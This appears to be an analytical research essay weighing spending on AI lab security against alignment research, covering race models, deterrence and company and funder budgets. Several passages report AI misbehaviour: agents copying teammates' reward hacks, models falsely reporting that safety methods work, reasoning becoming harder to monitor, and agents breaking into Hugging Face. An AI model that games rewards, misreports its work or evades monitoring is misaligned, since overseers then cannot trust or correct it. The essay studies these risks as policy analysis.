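Brundage's plan already looks realistic if alignment mostly needs thousands of careful experiments on known problems. If it needs a new idea, waiting for AI to produce one is much riskier.

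METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up. These findings are taken from the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the public version.

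METR's view of the danger from automated research has changed accordingly. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still called the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

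This acceleration supports one half of Brundage's argument and undermines the other. AI can take over a growing share of research, so some alignment work will cost much less later. But the same acceleration brings dangerous models closer, which leaves less time to do that work once it is cheaper and makes a five-year building project more likely to finish too late. Security's long construction times are a reason to start early only if the most dangerous models are still some years away.

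### Who checks the automated researchers?

The plan to automate alignment also needs AI systems that people can trust to do it. A misaligned model that helped to train its successor could pass on its own aims. Even without such aims, a model trained to score well might cheat by falsely reporting that a safety method works, which could do serious damage. Such a report would be harder to catch than bad code, which can visibly fail to run. A false claim that a model has no hidden aims, for example, may go unnoticed until the model acts on them.

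The agents that beat experienced researchers worked on problems where results are easy to check, because test scores decided whether a method worked. A funder probably shouldn't pay many more people to do this kind of work. But the agents could do it only because people had already written good tests for deception and the other problems.

Chen and colleagues contrast these easily measured failures with hard-to-supervise problems, such as overseeing a model that knows more than its judges or getting it to reveal what it knows. They cite Bowkis and others, who argue that using automated researchers on such problems can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets their errors through.

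In the earlier example, waiting was worth 180 researcher-years on average. If people can't safely use half the automated results because nobody can check them, that falls to 90, less than the 100 available now. This comparison also leaves out the head start that early work provides. Better tests for hidden aims would make later automated research more trustworthy, so it makes sense to develop them now.

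Companies could use some AI agents to check others, but this may work badly when the agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

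The cheating also carried over to a fresh problem with no shared record to copy from. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Gray Swan's low rates may therefore be a poor guide to how a large team of automated researchers would behave. A company would have to reject known cheats and also keep them out of the team's shared records.

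The agents' thinking is also becoming harder to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes make interpretability research more valuable and give funders a reason to pay for it before companies come to depend on automated researchers.

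### Security work can speed up too

Much of security is software, though Brundage treats security as physical and safety as digital. AI can look for flaws in a company's programs, write the fixes and watch its network for intruders. OpenAI said in its September report that it expects more capable systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. Some of the security budget can therefore wait for better AI, by the same reasoning Brundage applies to safety.

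The physical part of the work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a five-year programme consists of three years of construction, chip production and staff vetting, and two years of design and software. If AI made the design and software work four times as fast, the programme would still take three and a half years. Even if that work took no time at all, the programme would take three years. AI might also shorten the physical work, for instance by speeding up chip design, but it can do less to speed up laying concrete floors or checking staff backgrounds.

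Brundage's timing argument is therefore strongest for buildings, hardware and vetting, and much weaker for security as a whole. A funder could pay for those three early and expect software defences to get cheaper. But leaving known software flaws for a better model to fix is risky, because attackers can use that model too.

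## How does the risk of conflict between states change the answer?

When better security stops a state from stealing or inspecting a rival's models, that state may speed up its own programme, try to sabotage the rival's, or in the worst case start a war. Fear of conflict can therefore be a reason to spend either more or less on security.

### A leader, a thief and 17 months

The clearest numerical case for security comes from tlevin's exchange with Habryka on LessWrong. In tlevin's example, country X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a much better model and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent. Country Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months.

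Neither side is sure of these figures. X's 80% confidence interval is two to eight months for each of its own steps and five to 80 months for each of Y's. Y gives 10 to 40 months for each of its own steps and one to 16 for each of X's. tlevin argues that if Y steals the model, both sides will think Y could easily win, so X won't dare to slow down.

Without the theft, Y would need about 18 months to build a similar model, with an 80% interval of 12 to 24 months. X could count on 17 months, 12 before Y has the model and five for Y's work after that. X needs only eight months at full speed, so it could put over half its computing power into safety and would have time to negotiate.

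The 17-month figure contains an error, because five months is the low end for only one of the two steps Y has to complete. The table shows the effect of correcting this. The shares are based on the assumptions that X would take exactly eight months at full speed and that halving its computing power would double the time.

| | tlevin's figures | Counting both of Y's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest Y is likely to finish after a theft | 5 months | 10 months |
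| Earliest Y is likely to finish without a theft | 17 months | 22 months |
| Computing power X can spare for safety after a theft | None | 20% |
| Computing power X can spare for safety without a theft | 53% | 64% |

The theft costs X 12 months in both columns, so the main argument still holds. The claim that Y could easily win is weaker. By X's estimates, the two steps together would take X four to 16 months and Y 10 to 160, so the ranges overlap only between 10 and 16 months. If each side's errors are lognormal and independent of the other's, and each country's two steps run equally fast or slow, Y has about a 9% chance of winning. Y's own estimates give the same result. But 9% may be enough to frighten a government that thinks losing would be nearly as bad as extinction, which is how tlevin describes both sides.

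Some other assumptions also favor the case for security. Y gets the full benefit of a stolen model without needing X's methods, and X spends the time it gains on safety. But the assumption that Y steals only once weakens that case. If Y could also steal X's next model, Y's shortage of chips would slow it down much less.

### Would rivals race harder if they couldn't see each other?

Much of the fear in this example comes from uncertainty. If both sides knew that X needed eight months and Y needed 40, X would have time to slow down even after a theft.

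In a reply to tlevin, Habryka says he thinks a country will race harder if it suspects that its rival has a decisive model and can't check by stealing it. He guesses that the best arrangement would give major nations access to one another's models. He compares the situation to two equally matched nuclear powers that each think there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each builds more weapons to be safe, which leads the other to build still more. If they could count each other's weapons, they might both stop.

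Copying a rival's AI model differs in an important way from inspecting its missiles, because the country that copies the model acquires it and can use it to help build a better one. Extra warheads are also worth little to a country that already has thousands, whereas a country that stopped improving its AI might quickly fall behind. Habryka agreed that the spread of models that can do AI research is very worrying, though he suspects that computing power will matter more than who has the weights.

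Verified access would let a rival test a model without getting its weights. For example, X could let Y's experts send the model questions through a restricted connection. Habryka objects that Y couldn't easily tell whether it was testing X's best model, or whether X had secretly made the model perform worse. Another participant thought that considerable effort could produce a good enough system, and that spies might find out the model's true capabilities anyway. X would also have to limit the access enough to prevent distillation. Even so, verified access looks like a better way to calm a rival than theft, because it can show the rival how capable a model is without handing the model over.

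### Does security make winning more valuable?

Better security could also encourage racing by making victory last longer. *Hot Take*, a short forum post arguing that securing AI labs could make things worse, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much profit or military advantage from training one, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Small improvements in security would move the world towards the second extreme.

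The post acknowledges that this reasoning makes a bad prediction. States can almost certainly steal the leading companies' model weights already, so investors should be holding back, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely reason is that a model's profits also depend on the company's chips and customers, which a thief can't copy. Investors may therefore care much less about theft than governments do. If so, extra security would do little to speed up commercial development but could still raise the stakes between states.

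Greenblatt answers the argument about incentives differently. He says the choice is about when extreme security arrives, not whether there is any security. He describes a company with weak security that builds a model for commercial reasons. The model makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it immediately. The US government then locks the company down, but has to race because China has the model too. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

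This argument is persuasive if governments will eventually insist on strong security, because that security will then make winning more valuable whatever funders do now. Early funding only affects whether the theft happens before then. Greenblatt acknowledges the counterargument that an unprepared company might have to pause to improve its security. He is sceptical that it would, and he thinks the pause might come too early to be much use. Habryka doubts the premise, because he expects companies will never be able to keep determined states out.

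### Formal models of a race

Economists and political scientists have modelled the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

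A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures "enmity". If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that teams differ more in capability, so cutting corners matters less. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
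|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in the two-team examples. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but it wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. Its level of safety is then the gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

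The model doesn't include theft, but its formula can help compare theft's opposing effects. Theft narrows the gap, which makes the leader less careful. It also lowers e, because losing is less harmful when the loser can copy the winner's AI model, and this makes the leader more careful. Suppose that with weak security the gap is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.4. If strong security widened the gap to 0.8 and raised e to 1, the safety level would rise to 0.8, because the gap would grow fourfold while e only doubled. If the gap grew by only half, to 0.3, and e still doubled, the safety level would fall to 0.3.

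Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their set-up but limit it to two states and let luck affect the result. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

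More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Making states' capabilities public has two opposite effects: states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, a parameter called m. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

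They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented some of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, also in October 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later.

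So Habryka's case for openness is strongest when the leader is far ahead and the winner won't take everything. Theft tends to erase that lead, and if the leader finds out, both states know they are close. These models therefore give some support to guarding the weights while letting rivals verify what the AI can do. That support weakens if the winner of a race to superintelligence would take almost everything, as many people who fear conquest expect.

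In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own dangerous technology. This makes both states less careful, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. A thief running a stolen AI model could create the same problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state won't use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Stealing an AI model could let it catch up.

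None of these models includes war. In them, a state that expects to lose can only cut corners or give up, but a real state could also attack the winner.

### Could strong security provoke an attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project first, starting with covert attacks on training and moving on to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Because each side knows this, it should hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

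MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, so it conflicts directly with spending on the highest levels of security. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue SL5. Without SL5, rivals could see what a project was doing and stop it with a cyberattack instead of missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

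In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the leader. Delaney similarly argues that China may never fall far enough behind to need to attack if it can keep stealing American models, although its shortage of chips might leave it behind even with the same models.

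Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI development seriously enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

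Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development. The same figures also give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The attacks could be cyberattacks and need not mean war, but this is a large risk for a policy meant to keep the peace. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

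Many critics doubt that MAIM would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clear red line and a credible threat, and that the proposal so far has neither. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to track each other's progress well enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia and might attack by mistake.

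Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think a vague red line can deter. Nobody has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack, for example, though the United States hasn't said exactly what would trigger retaliation. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the incentive to attack, but the danger can still get worse if governments make threats they may later feel obliged to carry out.

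Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and harden its own. He notes that nuclear deterrence relied on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. He thinks strong security makes war less likely because it makes an attack less useful. Frelinger and Mueller also favour making the AI industry resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

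The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects it to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could dominate. He says that in early 2026, American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts also expected a gradual competition, in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

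Those attitudes make a preventive attack less likely for now, but they could change quickly. METR's October estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing twice as fast as before makes it harder to assume a gradual transition, although a doubling of speed is still far from an overnight leap. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current kinds of model can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might notice the danger late and have little time for diplomacy.

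RAND's study of preventive attack finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Strong security might help create such a monopoly, and the leader might then be tempted to attack a rival that was about to catch up, a danger that the debate about MAIM tends to miss.

Security spending could lose its advantage over alignment spending if it raised the risk of conflict even slightly. In the earlier additive example, security spending removed 0.18 percentage points of risk, of which 0.03 came from preventing conflict. If it instead raised the risk of conflict from 3% to 3.05%, its net benefit would fall to 0.10 points, the same as alignment's. A rise to 3.15% would cancel the benefit.

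People who fear war have a reason to fund alignment research, even though it does nothing to stop theft or sabotage. Delaney includes it among the measures worth having whether or not one supports MAIM, because the faster researchers can solve alignment, the shorter any pause in AI development would need to be. The list also includes research on verifying agreements, but it leaves out SL5 because the value of SL5 depends on whether MAIM's supporters or critics are right.

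### Why might someone want several competing projects?

If AI takeover were the only danger, it would make sense to have one careful project with a long lead. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely but fears coups or conquest may instead want several projects with similar models, because they could keep one another in check, whereas a single project might give its leaders power that nobody could resist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world.

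Suppose that having several projects instead of one halves the risk of a coup or conquest but, because the projects race, raises the risk of AI takeover by half. Someone who thinks a single project would carry a 2% risk of takeover and a 10% risk of a coup or conquest would see the total fall from 12% to 8% with several projects. Someone whose estimates are 20% and 2% would see it rise from 22% to 31%. The first person should therefore favor several projects and the second should favor one, even though they agree about the effects of competition.

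tlevin uses the race example to argue against theft, but he accepts this reasoning. He says more projects are probably better if misalignment is unlikely and coups or invasions are likely, or if being slightly ahead doesn't give an attacker a huge advantage. He adds that theft matters less if turning a stolen model into a global catastrophe takes enormous computing power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would be bad because it would concentrate power, though it calls the overall balance very unclear. A merger would end racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response. Merging might also make security easier because there would be less to protect. If three projects had equally powerful models, each with an independent 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be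 27%. Protecting all three projects properly would also cost much more than protecting one.

Someone who wants several AI projects to exist still has good reason to oppose theft. Theft gives models to whoever has the best spies, and that could be the government they fear will use AI for conquest. Deliberate sharing lets the developer choose the recipients and set conditions. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists both information security and shared access to AI capabilities as remedies. Someone who mainly fears a coup could therefore support strict protection for the weights while insisting that legislatures, courts and rival companies can use models about as capable as the government's.

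## Do funders, companies and governments spend as their risk estimates imply?

No published study has compared people's estimates of AI risk with how they divide money between security and alignment, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from grant announcements, company rules that tie precautions to particular dangers, and a few attempts to count who works on what. These sources show roughly where the money and staff go, but they seldom give the reasons.

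### How many people work in each field?

In January 2026 Chaver estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind. Many also do other work, so this is equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Within the total, 30 to 40 people worked on stopping the theft of models and methods, and 30 to 50 on stopping tampering. Only one to five worked on the problem of AI systems running without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months after the estimate.

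*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most recent broad count of the AI safety workforce, found about 600 full-time posts in technical safety, twice the estimate for 2022, and another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. On these figures, technical safety research has 10 to 15 times as many people as AI infrastructure security.

Neither count quite measures what a funder needs. The 600 includes people who forecast AI progress or test models for dangerous abilities, and about 20 at organisations listed in the count under AI security. It probably misses many people inside companies. Its figures of 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter calculated from past revisions that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

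Chaver's count has the same gap, and Chaver acknowledges that it misses non-public research. In April 2026, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, more people than Chaver found in the whole field.

Whether the split looks sensible depends heavily on this gap. Under the proportional rule in the earlier additive example, 50 security posts to 600 alignment posts would be right only if alignment work could address 12 times as much risk as security work. If takeover risk is 10%, security work would address about 0.8 percentage points. But in the example it addressed 1.0 point from takeover risk alone, so even someone who saw no risk from misuse or war would want more security staff.

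Adding Anthropic's 150 engineers brings security to 200 posts against 600, or 25% of the total, which is close to the 26% that the example recommends. The match is mostly luck, because the example's numbers are invented, some of those engineers work on reliability or privacy, and the 600 also leaves out company staff. Still, anyone who calls lab security neglected should say whether they count the companies' own employees.

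### Where do the grants go?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

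These totals don't separate security from alignment. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the funder's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, over two-fifths of that year's total. The rest covers fieldbuilding as well as security, so it can't be used to estimate security spending.

The biggest individual grants have gone to alignment and related research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that does mathematical and experimental alignment research. Resolution says $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is due more than $70 million over two years. The announcement mentions no grant of similar size for lab security, but there may be some, since funders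 choose which grants to publicise.

Concern about misuse can also lead funders to spend on things other than security and alignment, such as defences against epidemics. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million during 2026. Comparing only security and alignment spending would leave out these grants and understate the funder's concern about misuse.

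### What do companies promise for each risk?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links precautions to particular dangers in more detail than any other public document. It lists four kinds of capability and gives one set of plans for Anthropic and a more ambitious set for the whole industry.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
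|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current misuse filters, access rules and security controls, or better ones | Show that neither use of the service nor theft makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses | The same, with security at roughly SL4 |
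| Commit serious sabotage where people rely on it heavily | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Show that sabotage won't lead to catastrophe, using tests, monitoring and limits on access |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, and alignment tests | Security at roughly SL4, controls on insiders up to the chief executive, and a strong case that models have no dangerous aims |

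Fear of weapons and of automated research therefore leads to protection against theft, while fear of misalignment alone leads to monitoring and internal restrictions. Both sets of measures apply once AI can automate research. Even then, Anthropic recommends only about security level 4 (SL4). A state would probably make stealing such a model a top priority, and protecting against that would require SL5.

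Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations in the last column on its own. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a model that can automate research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Otherwise, a higher risk estimate need not lead the company to take more precautions.

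The company has also narrowed its promises about insiders. Its security standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them (Anthropic, 2026). That matters to people who fear a coup from inside a company.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a deadline of July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres, because it is building more of its own. On the same day it retired its alignment goal without replacing it, saying it needed to think more about which goals work best for alignment. An extra review of training data, one of the checks under the old goal, had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

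This is limited evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that roadmap goals aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic still does a lot of alignment research. Security work also suits deadlines better, because a company can list the controls it wants and count how many it has installed by July, while nobody knows how to set a date for making a model trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links the risks differently. It requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, found that high ability in biology or chemistry triggered security controls and misuse safeguards, while only hacking ability triggered safeguards against misalignment. This distinction is partly justified because a misaligned model that can't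 hack will struggle to escape supervision, but it might still do harm by deceiving people or sabotaging research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now lists loss of control as a separate risk, beside hacking, weapons and manipulation. The company's newer precautions serve both security and alignment. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and a warning triggers a security response that can interrupt the model. The cost of this system is hard to assign to either budget alone.

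Google DeepMind has also added misalignment to its formal rules. Its framework now covers harmful manipulation and systems that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm.

All these promises can change. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. If companies based these promises on their estimates of risk, they should have made them stricter as their models became more powerful. Weaker promises don't necessarily mean less spending, though, since Anthropic moved the 150 engineers two months after it gave up its unconditional promise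 in February 2026.

### What do companies actually spend?

Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports that describe its security, safeguards and alignment work, but doesn't require them to state what that work costs. Outside estimates don't provide these figures. Epoch AI, a research group, divides company spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety or security.

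The totals still show the difference in scale. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars for the year would cover about nine days of that spending. A small change in how one company uses its computing power could therefore matter more than all the work of the largest outside funder.

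In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough count of the people working on safety and argued that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error* puts the count at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It objects that alignment research, attacks on a company's own models, content rules and policy are different jobs, and that Olson doesn't define which ones count as safety.

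The objection is serious. Olson's count includes about 200 people at OpenAI, while the 2025 field count includes 15 technical researchers and ten governance staff there. OpenAI may have hired more people in the six months between the counts, but most of the eightfold difference must come from different definitions. A percentage this sensitive to job titles can't show whether a company gives alignment the weight that its leaders' stated fears suggest.

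Publications are no better as a measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates the safety share of companies' published research but cautions that this share may have little to do with their safety effort. Publications would be an even worse measure for comparing safety with security, since security teams have good reasons not to publish their best work.

### Do governments favour security?

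In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Despite the new name, the institute kept funding alignment. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertises jobs in teams for misuse, control and alignment, and offers academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000. The institute funds both control and alignment because it thinks control methods stop working reliably once models become too capable for people to check, so later systems will need to have the right aims.

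The AI Security Institute also runs a separate Alignment Project. Its *Our priority research areas* invites proposals to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", so the institute still covers misalignment under its new name. Its security work overlaps surprisingly little with lab security. Its plans for misuse deal mainly with jailbreaks, poisoned data and open-weight models, with little on protecting weights from theft.

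The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 2025 field count listed ten people there and 75 at the British institute. A US budget that separates alignment from lab security is harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists has called on the federal government to promote research into AI reliability and security, which suggests the federation thinks current efforts fall well short.

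Some American public bodies fund related work. Chaver lists the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among those protecting critical infrastructure, a field of 150 to 200 people. Protecting a power grid from AI-assisted hackers is useful, but it doesn't prevent model theft.

A government may also lack the information to spend according to risk. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security professionals in 2026 about AI threats, including loss of control. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one of the main findings was that the government can't verify what leading AI companies claim about their models. Respondents also worried that depending on the industry's expertise lets companies shape their own regulation. If officials can't check how dangerous or well guarded a model is, their budgets will partly reflect what companies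 tell them.

### What would experts fund?

The closest thing to a ranking of marginal value is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion) and on tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress). The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. The table shows some of the areas most relevant here.

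| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Protecting weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
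| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

The respondents favoured tests and monitoring, which can help with both misuse and misalignment. They thought access control was as important as tests for deception, but doubted that spending $10 million on it would achieve much. They had similar doubts about getting models to reveal what they know, which is one of the deepest problems in alignment, so they didn't simply prefer alignment to security.

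O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding tests and monitoring within two years, and larger security programmes over two to five years. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* likewise says that the most important security projects tend to need governments or large institutions. That advice fits a funder with $10 million, but Resolution's grant is 16 times that size. The experts' low scores for security may not apply to a grant that large, because nobody asked them to consider one.

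The scores are also weak evidence. Only four to nine people rated each area in the table, and they rated only subjects they knew, so the security and alignment scores come largely from different specialists. The harm threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026, and the 4.00 rating for stopping models from copying themselves out might well be higher now.

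### Do beliefs explain the pattern?

Beliefs about risk clearly have some influence on spending. Anthropic ties its protections against theft to its models' weapons capability, and the British institute funds alignment because it doubts that control will last. Coefficient Giving says it is growing faster because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it also wants organisations to be ready for new donors. But these are beliefs about timing, capability and what will work. None of these organisations has published evidence that it moved money because it came to see misuse as more likely than takeover, or the reverse.

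Some decisions have had little to do with the size of the risk. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its research on extreme security from May to September so that the same people could work on ordinary improvements. It had also come to doubt that it could isolate its networks within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic could have made the same decision even if its estimate of the risk of state theft had not changed.

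Commercial interest explains much of what companies do. A company will protect a valuable asset, but probably less than everyone else would want, because, as Brundage argues, it doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Protection at about SL3 fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody can buy SL5 quickly at any price. Commercial interest should also lead companies to spend on alignment, because customers want agents that do what they ask. Neither commercial interest nor difficulty explains why OpenAI left its hacking tests unmonitored, which looks more like an oversight, since monitoring would have cost little.

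National-security budgets should push governments towards spending on protection from foreign spies. The British evidence doesn't fit this well, since the AI Safety Institute continued to fund alignment after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. The American evidence fits slightly better, but the public money that Chaver identifies goes to protecting infrastructure and software rather than model weights.

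A shortage of people is the most convincing explanation for why so few security specialists work outside companies. Chaver thinks the field most needs experienced security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national-security work, and people with deep knowledge of AI hardware and systems. The companies want these people too. Many proposals also have no organisation that could build them, so a funder who thinks security is the better use of money might still find nobody to fund.

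Alignment has a milder version of the same problem. Resolution says it pays well above non-profit salaries but can't match the shares that leading companies offer, and part of its grant depends on successful hiring. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own growth. When staff are scarce, money goes to whichever field has a capable team ready to receive it, and in 2026 that has often been alignment.

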